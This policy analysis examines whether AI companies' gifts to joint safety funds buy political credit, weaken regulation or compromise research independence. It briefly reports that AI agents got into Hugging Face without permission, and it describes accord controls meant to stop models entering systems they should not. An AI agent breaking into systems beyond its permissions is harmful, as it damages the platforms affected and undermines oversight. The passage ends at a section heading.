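Participants in a survey experiment react to what the researchers tell them, but people following a real debate can also hear from the industry's opponents, as when Gizmodo called the $10 million "paltry". A voluntary programme may even increase support for a law, because a company that spends money on a problem is admitting that the problem exists. OpenAI explained its grant by saying that current methods may not work on more capable systems, which is a decent argument for regulating those systems.

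### Charity and access to government

Policy credit may get a company a better hearing without changing anybody's view of a law. *Gaining Access by Doing Good* (Werner, 2015) argues that policymakers judge companies by their reputation for social responsibility when deciding whom to let into the policymaking process. They have limited time, and a company's reputation is easier to check than the soundness of its advice.

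Donating to a safety fund probably gains the largest developers less access to government than it would gain a smaller company. A government that wants to regulate advanced AI has to talk to OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, because they build the systems and know most about them. A gift may make those meetings friendlier, but they would happen without it.

Better evidence comes from *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2020), which studied the charitable foundations of large US companies. It used tax returns to trace grants, and lobbying records to identify the issues each company lobbied on. It then counted how many of those issues came before each member of Congress's committees.

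As the committees of a member of Congress became more relevant to a company, the company's foundation gave more to charities in that member's district. Giving to a district fell when its member left Congress, then recovered. Charities with a politician on the board were more than four times as likely to receive corporate grants as similar charities without one.

Some of the gifts were small. In 2010, while Walmart was fighting Visa and Mastercard over credit card fees, the Walmart Foundation gave $6,000 to a charity named after Joe Baca, a California congressman on the House Financial Services Committee.

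To estimate how much corporate charity was political, Bertrand and colleagues compared it with contributions from political action committees (PACs), the funds through which US companies support candidates. When the number of issues linking a company to a legislator rose by 1%, PAC contributions rose by 0.637% and charitable giving by 0.040%. If PAC money is entirely political, and political charity responds to a legislator's importance in the same way, the political share of charity is

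0.040 ÷ 0.637 = 6.3%.

A 6.3% share of the $18 billion that American companies gave to charity in 2014 is about $1.13 billion, or 2.5 times the PAC contributions to candidates in the 2013–14 election cycle. The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that charity and PAC money respond equally to committee seats. If a seat increases the usefulness of PAC money twice as much as that of charity, the share doubles to 12.6%.

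These figures partly support the critics, because they make it hard to treat corporate giving as separate from politics. But on the main estimate, over 90% of the giving did not follow politics in this way. We also can't tell from an average whether a particular gift, such as OpenAI's, was political, and Bertrand and colleagues could not measure what the companies received in return.

Their explanation of why such gifts please politicians does fit the Alignment Project. Members of Congress like to claim credit for good things in their districts, including grants from charities. OpenAI's £5.6 million gift to the British government fund let ministers announce a bigger fund without spending more public money. Voters may then think better of both the company and the politician, which gives the politician a reason to keep the company happy. A government body also received about a fifth of the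 fund from a company that the same government might have to regulate.

Companies can influence rules through the charities they fund. *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) examined comments on proposed US federal rules from 2003 to 2016. Agencies must publish a proposed rule and consider public comments before finalizing it. Comments from non-profits carry weight partly because officials expect them to be independent of business.

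"Hall of Mirrors: Corporate Philanthropy and Strategic Advocacy" found that a non-profit was 76% more likely to comment on the same proposed US federal rule as a company if the company's foundation had given it money in the previous year. Grantees' comments were also closer in content to the company's than those of other non-profits. When a recent grantee had commented, the agency's discussion of the final rule was closer to the company's comment, and the agency was more likely to cite the company.

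Companies may be buying opinions, or they may be choosing useful moments to give money to groups that already agree with them. The second explanation is harder to accept because a given non-profit's comments were closest to the company's just after a gift, but it remains possible. Even then, officials can be misled, because they don't know that a company's money brought one side of the argument to their attention.

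One episode in the paper resembles the charge against the safety funds. The Coca-Cola Foundation gave an unrestricted $1 million to the American Association of Pediatric Dentistry. The association had called soft drinks "a significant factor" in tooth decay, but after the gift it called the evidence "unclear".

Companies' influence through grantees works best when nobody notices the connection. A Monsanto executive, discussing grantees who would defend the company's weedkiller, wrote in 2010 that the key was "keeping Monsanto in the background". Donors to joint safety funds, however, want people to know they gave. A lawmaker who hears from a researcher with an Alignment Project grant can easily find out that OpenAI supported the fund. The funds' administrators also choose the grantees, so a company can't pick a friendly group just before a vote. That protection is weaker at the AI Safety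 Fund, which the companies' own industry body now manages.

Bertrand's method would suit the AI funds well. The critics would have a strong case if grantees became more likely to oppose strict AI rules after receiving money, or began to use their donors' arguments. Without such a shift, the case would be weaker, though the donors could still gain from having their names on the fund.

### Gifts announced at political moments

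Several gifts from developers have been announced when governments were paying attention to AI. The AI Safety Fund was announced a week before the first international summit on AI safety, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. The UK government announced OpenAI's £5.6 million on 20 February 2026, as the AI Impact Summit in India was closing. In November 2026 OpenAI announced its $2 million for research on AI and children together with its signature on a charter at the Paris Peace Forum, an annual conference on international cooperation.

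The timing is surely deliberate, but that doesn't show that the gifts changed any policy. Governments want announcements for their summits and press companies to provide them, so a summit may have prompted a gift that would otherwise have come later or never. Other launches were not tied to a summit, such as when OpenAI opened its Fast Grants in December 2023 and when Anthropic and Amazon Web Services joined the Alignment Project in July 2025.

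Ministers' statements in February are more revealing than the date. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, argued that AI would not deliver its full benefits until the public trusted it. He called trust "one of the biggest barriers to AI adoption" and said alignment research addressed it directly. The government's announcement also linked progress in alignment to wider use of AI in public services.

The government presented safety research, partly paid for by AI developers, as a reason for the public to trust AI in general, which lends legitimacy to more than the two companies. A sceptic could reply that trust should wait for the results of the research, and the government was only announcing the first grants. But the ministers did not suggest that the gifts made regulation unnecessary, or promise the donors anything.

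OpenAI's November announcement linked funding and legislation more directly. According to EconoTimes, the company repeated its support for comprehensive legislation on AI and young people, including requirements for age-appropriate protections, parental tools, regular risk assessments and "meaningful accountability". It also said it planned to engage with European policymakers as the EU Kids Act develops.

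A company trying to prevent any law would not normally list what the law should contain, but supporting a law can be a way of shaping it. In Rodrigo Ochigame's account of the ethics boom, companies favoured moderate rules as an alternative to strict ones. OpenAI asked that the law also preserve young people's access to AI tools, and its $2 million gift for research on children makes it a more welcome participant in that discussion. Whether the gift weakens the law will depend on what the final text requires compared with earlier drafts.

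Hearings and consultations would provide better evidence of pre-emption than dates. The strongest evidence would be a company telling lawmakers that its contribution to a safety fund is a reason to vote against a binding rule, and lawmakers then repeating the argument. A company only mentioning a fund in a list of its safety work would be much weaker evidence, since the list might include many larger items.

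### Rules and investigations that came anyway

Governments have passed binding rules since the funds began. Illinois has passed an AI law, SB 315, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's rules on developers of general-purpose models, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover. For OpenAI, 3% of its 2025 revenue would be about $390 million, or 52 times its grant to the Alignment Project. Penalties that large give companies a strong motive to seek lighter rules, but their existence is evidence that the gifts did not stop the rules.

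The donors have also come under investigation. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, opened an inquiry into several leading AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI. In *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), the law firm Baker Botts expected the FTC to compel executives to testify and companies to produce documents. The firm linked the tougher enforcement to a series of security breaches by AI agents, including one in July when many agents got into the open-source platform Hugging Face without permission.

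The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also warned against letting companies use safety concerns to lobby for regulations that would protect them from competition, which is the opposite of pre-empting regulation. If other officials share his suspicion, a reputation for safety could hurt a company in Washington, since any rule it supports may look like an attempt to keep smaller rivals out.

Public demand for action also seems strong. In the US midterm elections of November 2026, Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress, and several incoming committee chairs promised investigations of technology companies. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidates. The poll combined AI with data centres, which many people oppose because of their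 effects on local power and land, so it doesn't measure support for AI safety laws.

These events show that the credit from the funds was not enough to prevent regulation, but they can't rule out a smaller effect. A law might have been stricter, or come a year earlier, if the companies had given nothing, and nobody can observe what would have happened.

Other causes of delay are much easier to see. Lau and colleagues relayed a report that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special House panel on AI because it would take over some of their responsibilities. Such disputes could delay a federal law for months without any company's involvement.

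Political spending is another possible influence on regulation. In February 2026, the month of OpenAI's grant, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a political group that favours AI safeguards. Leading the Future, a group that opposes strict state laws on AI, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments, nearly three times the size of the whole Alignment Project. Its backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. His money is his own, not OpenAI's, but politicians may not care much about the difference.

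A company that wanted to influence a law would surely trust $20 million of campaign money more than a research grant, since campaign money can determine who writes the law. The size of political spending therefore makes it less likely that a gift to a safety fund was the decisive influence, but it doesn't make the gift harmless. A lobbyist may still find a grant useful because it is the company's only expense that looks disinterested. Anthropic's $20 million supported regulation, so not all the political money opposes it.

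### The White House accord

The clearest recent victory for self-regulation came on 29 September 2026, when Donald Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Basu (2026) summarised its terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president presented the administration's approach as working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

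The accord is one page long. The companies agreed to meet regularly, set safety standards and adopt four layers of control:

- Controls during training and deployment, to monitor models for dangers such as cyberattacks and to stop them from gaining access to systems they shouldn't enter.
- An internal team that checks whether those controls work and fixes problems.
- Outside auditors who assess the controls independently.
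- An independent committee of each company's board, which reviews the audits and enforces remedies.

No government body enforces any of this. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", and Baker Botts reported that some commentators had questioned how strict and clear the controls were.

The accord also reversed policy, at least in part, which is the outcome critics of voluntary action fear. In June the president had ordered a voluntary system for the government to examine advanced models before release. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), an analysis by another law firm, Crowell & Moring, observed that the White House then appeared to reverse course, even as calls for regulation were growing.

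The joint safety funds had little visible part in it. The four layers concern the companies' own conduct, and none involves paying for outside research. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed, and all three have given to a joint fund. Meta, Nvidia and xAI also signed, although none is a named donor to the AI Safety Fund or the Alignment Project. Microsoft and Amazon have given to the funds but were not among the six signatories.

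A company didn't need to give to a fund to receive the administration's light treatment. The administration had its own reasons for preferring self-regulation, since it wanted to promote American AI and had repeatedly rejected broad federal legislation. Critics could argue that the donors' good reputation spread to the whole industry, so Meta and xAI benefited from gifts they didn't make. That is possible, but the administration's own motives are a simpler explanation.

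Voluntary commitments may also make later rules stricter. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) noted that such commitments can gradually shape what people consider reasonable conduct, even for companies that never signed. A court might ask, for example, why a developer had no outside audit when its competitors had promised one. A pledge to give money to a fund is less useful here because it sets no standard for building or releasing a model.

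### The break-even point

The critics' comparison of research with lost rules implies that a gift does net harm if its credit lowers the chance of a rule by more than R ÷ V, the value of the research divided by the value of the rule. Nobody knows either value, so the table uses a range of assumptions to show the largest fall, in percentage points, that research funded by OpenAI's £5.6 million could offset.

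| Value of the rule | Research worth £5.6 million | Research worth £56 million |
|---|---|---|
| £100 million | 5.6 | 56 |
| £1 billion | 0.56 | 5.6 |
| £10 billion | 0.056 | 0.56 |
| £100 billion | 0.0056 | 0.056 |

A similar calculation applies to delay. If a rule would be worth £1 billion a year, research worth £5.6 million makes up for a delay of about two days, and research worth £56 million makes up for about 20 days. A legislature can lose that much time over a holiday, so even a slight delay caused by the credit would make the gift a net loss for the public.

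Suppose OpenAI's grant lowers a law's chance of passing by 0.1 percentage points. The gift then does net harm if the law is worth more than £5.6 billion, or £56 billion on the higher value of the research. The evidence on the American accord suggests that the effect of any one gift there was close to zero. It could be larger in Britain, where the government runs the fund and ministers publicly thanked the donors.

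The research can also change the chance of a law, usually by raising it. A test that finds a dangerous ability in a model gives lawmakers a reason to act, and a reliable test gives them something they can require. If the donor's credit lowers the chance of a rule by 0.3 percentage points and the research raises it by 0.4, the gift helps however valuable the rule is. The harm condition should therefore subtract any increase due to the research from the fall due to the credit. This favours the AI Safety Fund's evaluations over more theoretical work, which is likely to affect legislation more slowly.

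People who think AI could cause a catastrophe may expect the table to count heavily against the funds, since they place a very high value on a good law. But they should also place a high value on good safety research. Let D be the expected damage from AI, and suppose the research would remove a fraction r of it and the law a fraction l. Then R is rD and V is lD, and the threshold is

rD ÷ lD = r ÷ l.

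The size of the danger does not affect whether OpenAI's grant does net harm, because the expected damage cancels out. If the grant would remove a millionth of the danger and the law a thousandth, the grant does net harm when it lowers the chance of the law passing by more than 0.1 percentage points. This threshold depends on how much of the danger the research would remove compared with the law, counting only research that would not have gone ahead without the grant.

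## Whether the research is independent and would otherwise go unfunded

Research from a joint safety fund, however good, counts in a donor's favour only if it would not have happened without the donor. Additionality is the share of funded work that meets this condition. The research should also be independent, because a funder that favours questions or researchers that suit it can end up with a lopsided body of work even if every researcher is honest.

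### Applications and awards

The Alignment Project's first call drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to the AI Security Institute. The Institute judged each application on its relevance, feasibility, originality and team, and on whether anyone could act on the results. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or about one in 13 of all applications. The funded projects are in eight countries, according to the UK government.

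The AI Safety Fund's second round covered biosecurity, cybersecurity, tests of AI agents, and AI-generated text, images and audio. The Frontier Model Forum chose 11 projects from over 100 proposals and gave them more than $5 million in total, an average of about $455,000 each.

These numbers show that many more researchers want the money than can have it, but not whether the funded research would otherwise have gone unfunded. A rejected applicant may have had a weak proposal or later won a grant elsewhere, and a successful applicant may have had other offers. The total also depends on how easy it is to apply. The Institute planned to send its first responses a week after the deadline, so the opening form was probably short.

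The shortlist is better evidence of need. At the average grant of £450,000, the £15 million the Alignment Project had at launch would have paid for about 33 projects. The £12 million that arrived in February 2026 paid for the other 27 or so, including about 12 covered by OpenAI's share. The Institute seems to have awarded the whole fund in one round, so a lack of money was probably one reason it turned down 41 shortlisted proposals. OpenAI's claim that its grant let the Institute fund more of the vetted projects is therefore very likely true.

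It doesn't follow that those 12 projects would have died without OpenAI. Their leaders could have applied to somebody else.

The Institute could estimate how often projects would go ahead without its money by following up the 41 proposals it turned down. If 16 of them went ahead within a year with other funding, about 39% of such projects would happen anyway, and additionality would be about 61%. That figure would be an upper limit, because the 60 winners presumably had better proposals and would have found other backers more easily. It would also leave out projects that went ahead in a smaller form. The Institute already knows whom to ask, and a short questionnaire would cost almost nothing compared with £27 million.

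### What a grant changes

The answer probably varies a lot between grantees. Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, the economists working on incentives for AI systems, hold named chairs at Yale and MIT. Their universities would have paid them to do research without a grant, though perhaps on auctions or financial markets. For people like them, a grant mostly changes what they study, so it adds to AI safety research without adding much to research as a whole.

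LawZero, a non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded, won an Alignment Project grant to develop "Scientist AI", a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. LawZero exists to do this kind of work, and Bengio is one of the best-known scientists in the field, so the project would probably have gone ahead in some form without the grant.

In the LessWrong post *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking*, a grantmaker discusses a colleague who had funded dozens of projects. The grantmaker thought that many of the people running them would otherwise have stayed out of the field. This is one funder's opinion of a colleague's grants, and it concerns a philanthropic programme rather than a joint fund. Still, it fits the Bergemann and Morris case and suggests that additionality is highest when a fund recruits people from other fields.

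Some kinds of research are also harder to fund than others. For *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. Participants agreed that the field needs more research with human subjects and named time, funding and access to subjects as the main obstacles. Randomised trials remain rare because they cost so much.

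At least two of the AI Safety Fund's 11 projects seem to fit that gap. Morgan State University is comparing how people perform cybersecurity work with and without AI tools, and the company Nemesys Insights is running a "human uplift" study, which measures how much AI helps people do something dangerous. Two others, at the University of Toronto and the Institute for Decentralized AI, are about groups of interacting AI systems. Delaney and colleagues found no papers on that subject by the three leading developers. The remaining projects are mostly tests and monitoring tools, which have more potential backers.

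### Other money for the same work

The AI Safety Fund's $10 million was a noticeable sum for the field when the fund opened in October 2023, but it is much less noticeable now. Coefficient Giving, the philanthropic organisation formerly called Open Philanthropy, committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August alone and expected to pass $1 billion this year. At August's rate, it commits the equivalent of the AI Safety Fund every day and of the Alignment Project in a little over three days.

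One of Coefficient Giving's grants overlaps closely with the Alignment Project's subject. In July 2026 it awarded $160 million to Resolution, a non-profit founded the month before to work on the theory of alignment. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) quotes Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, calling it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet". According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, the base is $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing power it needs. Coefficient Giving is initially the only funder. Resolution will pass a small part of the money on to other alignment researchers, so it is becoming an alternative to the joint funds.

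The base alone is three times the size of the Alignment Project. The decision took six weeks from the first conversation, compared with nearly seven months for the Alignment Project's first round, although a funder can judge one applicant faster than 800.

Other donors' giving is growing too. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a list on the Effective Altruism Forum, shows Longview Philanthropy's giving rising from $60 million in 2025 to an expected $350 million in 2026. Giving by the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, rises from nothing to $250 million. These are forecasts, and some money appears twice because the funders give through one another. If the forecast for the foundation is right, it will give 33 times as much in a year as OpenAI gave the Alignment Project.

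So a company's gift is probably less likely than in 2023 to support work that would otherwise go unfunded. But more money doesn't always reach more projects. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* describes dozens of philanthropists who hope to give tens of billions of dollars, and very few people who can find and vet projects for them. Coefficient Giving closed an open call for proposals because it needed the staff for other work. The post was advertising jobs, so it calls for some caution, but few funders would invent a shortage that makes them look slow.

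In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) described recommending grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. He had struggled to find worthy applicants in 2021, but by 2025 there were more good applications, and many of the organisations behind them were growing beyond what the fund could support.

The shortage of grantmakers helps OpenAI's case because the AI Security Institute had already vetted the projects, so OpenAI's cash could go straight to those that reviewers had approved. But it also weakens the case, since a philanthropist with plenty of money and few vetted projects should have been glad to fund the same list. OpenAI's money was easy to replace if several of the 41 rejected proposals have since found donors, but worth more than its size suggests if most have not.

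### Value per dollar at three levels of additionality

Additionality affects the cost of research as well as the credit for it. The table applies three levels of additionality to OpenAI's $7.5 million (£5.6 million), assuming that each dollar of new research is worth a dollar to the public. Critics worry that the credit from a gift makes a good law less likely, so the last column shows how far the chance of a law worth £1 billion would have to fall to cancel out the benefit of the new research.

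| Additionality | New research | Cost of each dollar of new research | Fall in the law's chance that it offsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $1.5 million | $5.00 | 0.11 percentage points |
| 50% | $3.75 million | $2.00 | 0.28 percentage points |
| 80% | $6 million | $1.25 | 0.45 percentage points |

OpenAI paid for between about two and a half and nearly ten projects that would not otherwise have existed, depending on whether 20% or 80% of its funding went to work that would otherwise have gone unfunded. Nobody has measured the actual share. For the projects it funded in February 2026, about half is a reasonable guess, because the largest new philanthropic grants came later in the year.

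The table is too harsh if the other donor finds a good use for the money it saves. Suppose Coefficient Giving would have funded one of these projects, and OpenAI's gift lets it pay for the next project on its own list, which is worth 60% as much per dollar. With additionality a, each dollar OpenAI gives is then worth

a + 0.6(1 − a).

That comes to 68 cents at 20% additionality, 80 cents at 50% and 92 cents at 80%. The best case is then about a third higher than the worst, instead of four times as high. But if grantmakers are scarcer than money, the other donor has no next project ready to fund, its savings go unspent, and the figures in the table are correct.

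### What the grantees have produced

The Alignment Project's grantees have had their money for less than a year, so it is too early to judge their results. The AI Safety Fund paid its first grants in 2024 and promised to publish the results on its website. When the Forum announced the 2025 grantees, it looked forward to their "scientific contributions and impact" but listed no papers or test results from the earlier round. Its page on the fund links to grant announcements and does not mention findings.

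A published list would help the companies as much as the public. If the first round produced useful tests, defenders could point to those tests rather than the size of the fund.

The best evidence of independence would be a fund publishing a result that one of its donors disliked, as the Health Effects Institute did with its air pollution findings. Several of the AI Safety Fund's projects could produce such a result. SecureBio's tests might show that a member company's agents can carry out steps towards large-scale harm, and the uplift study might show that a product on sale makes attackers more capable. The Forum has reported no such result on its pages so far.

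The non-profit FAR.AI received a grant from the AI Safety Fund, which Google helped found and finance, and still published criticism of a Google model. In *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it rated the model's safeguards far weaker than those on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. It is unclear whether any of the fund's money paid for the leaderboard, so this is evidence about FAR.AI's independence and only indirectly about the fund's.

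### Who chooses the grantees

OpenAI's claim that it had no influence on the Alignment Project's selection fits the dates of the first round. Applications closed in September 2025, and OpenAI joined in February 2026, after expert reviewers had judged the proposals. Its money could change how many proposals the Institute funded, but not their content.

Anthropic and Amazon Web Services backed the project from its launch, before anyone had applied. There is no evidence that they shaped the call, and its range of subjects, from cryptography to cognitive science, is wider than most companies' own research. But if the Institute ever seeks money for another round, its staff will know which companies paid for the last one, and hoping for more could influence how they spend the money even if the companies ask for nothing.

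An advisory board leads the Alignment Project, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost*. The board's members include Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who joined OpenAI's board of directors in 2024, and Bengio, whose LawZero won one of the grants. According to the Institute, reviewers and a separate moderation board assessed the full proposals, so the advisers may have had no part in the decisions. Links like these are hard to avoid in a small field, but the Institute could remove most of the doubt by publishing its conflict-of-interest rules and saying who recused themselves from which decisions.

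The Institute also has its own interests. It belongs to a government department that wants the public to trust and use AI, and its choice of grants can reflect that aim even if no company is involved.

Company donors are much closer to the decisions at the AI Safety Fund. The Meridian Institute, an outside administrator, still ran the fund when the calls for the second round went out in late 2024. The Forum, the companies' own body, had taken over by the time it announced the winners in December 2025. It described the review as "rigorous" but did not name the reviewers or say whether the fund's advisory committee still had a role.

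The topics therefore date from the outside administrator's time, but the winners were announced later. The Forum alone will make the next grants. It plans to spend the remaining money on "narrowly-scoped" projects that address "urgent bottlenecks", and it will presumably decide what counts as a bottleneck. This has some merit, because the companies know where their safety work is stuck. But developers already want to solve the bottlenecks in their own work, so research on them is usually the kind that least needs outside money. A study of whether companies should build a certain kind of system at all would be unlikely to count as addressing a bottleneck.

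The Forum could cheaply restore some of the research's independence by separating sponsors from studies, as the Health Effects Institute does. A fund with a few million dollars left could hand the selection and review of studies to a university or another non-profit.

### Choosing among honest researchers

A funder can shift a field's conclusions without ever discussing results with its grantees. The philosophers Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner named this effect "industrial selection" in 2017. Researchers differ in their methods and in the questions that interest them. If a company funds those whose methods tend to suit it, their side of the field grows, even if no one lies or changes their mind.

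Suppose 100 researchers test AI models for a dangerous ability. Half use method A, which finds the danger in 60% of tests, and half use method B, which finds it in 20%. Each publishes one paper a year, so 40 of the 100 papers report danger. A fund then supports 20 of the researchers who use method B, and each of them publishes three papers a year instead of one. Of the 140 papers now published each year, 90 use method B and 48 report danger, so the share reporting danger has fallen from 40% to 34%.

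The share of papers reporting danger falls further if publishing helps people get jobs. When universities hire in proportion to papers published, about 64% of the next generation uses method B. The same grants to 20 of them then bring the share down to about 30%, even though the fund has rejected no findings and every paper is an honest report of an honest test.

*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes how drug companies supported researchers whose methods tended to show that drugs for irregular heartbeats were safe and effective. The funding helped those researchers rise to prominence. A large trial later found that some of the drugs increased deaths.

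A company can also influence policy without funding anyone. In a 2020 model by Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, a propagandist passes policymakers the genuine studies that favour its side and leaves out the others. Small studies make this easy, because some will miss a real danger by chance.

Publishing every result, good or bad, protects against selective sharing. The AI Safety Fund has promised to put results on its website, which would provide that protection if the Forum kept the promise. Publication doesn't protect against industrial selection, which happens before there are any results. The defence against that is a mixed portfolio, which outsiders can check by reading the list of grants.

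By that standard, the two joint funds differ. The Alignment Project's 60 grants range across mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science, so any bias towards one method would have to be subtle. The AI Safety Fund's grants are mostly for testing. ARM Fund's *The case for independent AI safety funding* made that complaint early on, arguing that companies favour research that matches their strengths and neglect areas such as alignment theory. ARM Fund was seeking donations to a rival fund, but the list of 2025 grantees largely supports its complaint. Still, a fund can prefer testing without preferring reassuring results, and test results can alarm people more than theorems do.

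### Evidence from research on technology companies

Social media companies have paid for research on their own products for longer than AI developers have paid into safety funds. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, examined 295 articles by 1,210 authors in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. They looked for authors whom Meta, X, Google or Microsoft had recently funded, employed or worked with.

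Bak-Coleman and colleagues found industry ties behind 49% of the articles, but a reader could spot a tie in only 20%. Of the 227 articles whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had ties that the journals' own rules would have covered. A tenth of the authors accounted for 79% of the support. After including editors and an estimate for anonymous reviewers, the team concluded that about four in five articles had some link to the industry. On average, articles with industry ties got about twice as much attention as the others.

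The ties were also more common than expected in research on why people share misinformation, and rarer in research on how the platforms work. That is what one would expect if companies preferred studying users' behaviour to studying their own designs. The data can't show whether companies changed what researchers studied or picked researchers who were already studying it, but the effect on the balance of the field is much the same either way.

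A "tie" in this count can be as slight as having once written a paper with a company's employee, so 49% is not the share of research that companies controlled. The count may also miss many ties. Bak-Coleman and colleagues checked editors' CVs and found that public records had revealed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded the editors. Two of the researchers declared that the centre where they work has received money and cloud credits from Microsoft.

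*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity, and Larger Recency Bias* (Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues, 2025) covers about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. Companies funded 10% of the papers published from 2018 to 2022, public and non-profit bodies funded 51%, and the rest acknowledged no funder. About 12% of the company-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of those with other funders and 2% of those that acknowledged none. The companies may have backed better researchers, or their money and reputation may have brought the papers more readers.

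Some of these findings carry over to joint safety funds better than others.

Social media companies' control over data is a poor parallel for donations to joint safety funds. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe a collaboration on elections in which Meta had to approve every experimental design, an arrangement the independent observer called "independence by permission". A company that gives cash to the Alignment Project has no such veto. Developers' control over access to their AI models is a closer parallel. Meta and X cut back researchers' access to their data after years of offering it freely, and a developer could do the same to outside testers who depend on its newest models.

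Any fund that returns to grantees it knows risks concentrating its support. Both joint funds publish their grantees' names, so outsiders could measure that concentration after a few rounds.

Pooling reduces each donor's influence, but it also makes the donors harder to see. A researcher whose paper acknowledges the AI Security Institute has followed the rules, but a reader would think the government paid, even though a fifth of the money came from OpenAI. Gnewuch and colleagues identified company funding by looking for company names in acknowledgements, so their method would count this paper as publicly funded. It would probably also miss company money given through the AI Safety Fund. The administrators could fix this by asking grantees to list the fund's corporate donors in every paper.

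### Evaluators who refuse developers' money

Some testing organisations avoid the problem by refusing money from the companies they assess. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, takes no funding from AI companies and no donations made or directed by employees of the leading developers. It believes independent funding helps keep its research accurate.

Refusing company money makes it harder for METR to hire. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, explained that checking developers' increasingly complex safety arguments takes people who might otherwise work for the developers, so METR has to compete with them for staff. METR still uses large amounts of free computing on the companies' models and needs their cooperation to test systems before release. Its funders include Schmidt Sciences and the Packard Foundation, both of which also gave to the AI Safety Fund, and the AI Security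 Institute, which runs the Alignment Project. Those donors were evidently willing to fund independent evaluation directly, without companies contributing too.

According to its *Support us* page, Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, gets most of its income from grants and donations, but it does take money from large AI companies, including Google, and it built a leading mathematics benchmark with OpenAI. A research group that mainly forecasts has less reason to refuse developers' money than one that has to tell a developer its model is dangerous.

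Philanthropy can also pay for an investigation that a company has invited. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported that OpenAI brought in outside groups to examine how its agents had broken into Hugging Face, including Redwood Research, which runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. That grant is about the size of the whole Alignment Project.

Philanthropic money is less independent of AI developers than it looks. Berger expects new AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American giving, though Stan noted that this depends on Anthropic and OpenAI listing their shares. If 1% of that went to AI safety, it would provide $400 million a year, about 11 times the size of the Alignment Project. In October 2026, before Anthropic listed its shares, Chen wrote in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* that existing donors were probably heavily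 invested in AI as well. He named Jaan Tallinn, a donor to the AI Safety Fund, and Dustin Moskovitz, whose foundation supplies most of Coefficient Giving's money. Chen called this a suspicion and gave no figures for their holdings.

A donor whose fortune depends on AI companies has something to lose from a strict law, even if the donor has never asked a grantee for anything. If the AI industry crashed, gifts from such donors and from the companies could shrink together, just when research would depend most on governments. The Alignment Project is better placed for a crash than the AI Safety Fund because it includes public money.

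## Ways to tie credit to the size of the contribution

The mildest remedy is to publish how much each company gave, which would make much of the argument about credit easier to settle. Stronger remedies would set a target share of spending for companies to contribute, deny credit to those that fall short, or make contributions compulsory.

### Publishing the amounts

A fund's administrator could publish a table of how much each company had pledged, how much it had paid so far and how much it spent on research in its latest full year. Credits would need a separate column showing the price used to value them and how much researchers had used. OpenAI's entry for the Alignment Project would show $7.5 million against $19.18 billion in research spending, or 0.039%. Amazon's "up to £5 million" in cloud credits would count as a pledge until grantees used them.

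Publishing the amounts would cost almost nothing and let people compare contributions. Participants in Klein and Epley's experiments gave more credit for larger gifts when they saw several givers side by side, but a list of names without amounts doesn't allow that comparison. The AI Security Institute could make publication a condition of being named as a backer. The research figures are also becoming easier to find, since Anthropic became a listed company in November 2026 and will have to publish regular accounts.

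The main objection to tying credit to the size of a gift is that a company that gave little might withdraw to avoid embarrassment. In the worst case for the Alignment Project, where Microsoft supplied all of the roughly £6.4 million that didn't come from OpenAI in February, the fund would lose enough money for about 14 average projects if Microsoft withdrew. But a gift that large wouldn't be embarrassing. The smallest gifts are most at risk, so the likely loss is much lower.

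Disclosure is harder when a company gives access instead of money. In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's systems. The programme OpenAI announced in November placed staff from four organisations inside the company. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and that none could see OpenAI's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Listing the contribution as "access for four evaluators" would leave out this dispute, so the administrator would have to describe what the evaluators could do.

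### A target share of research budgets

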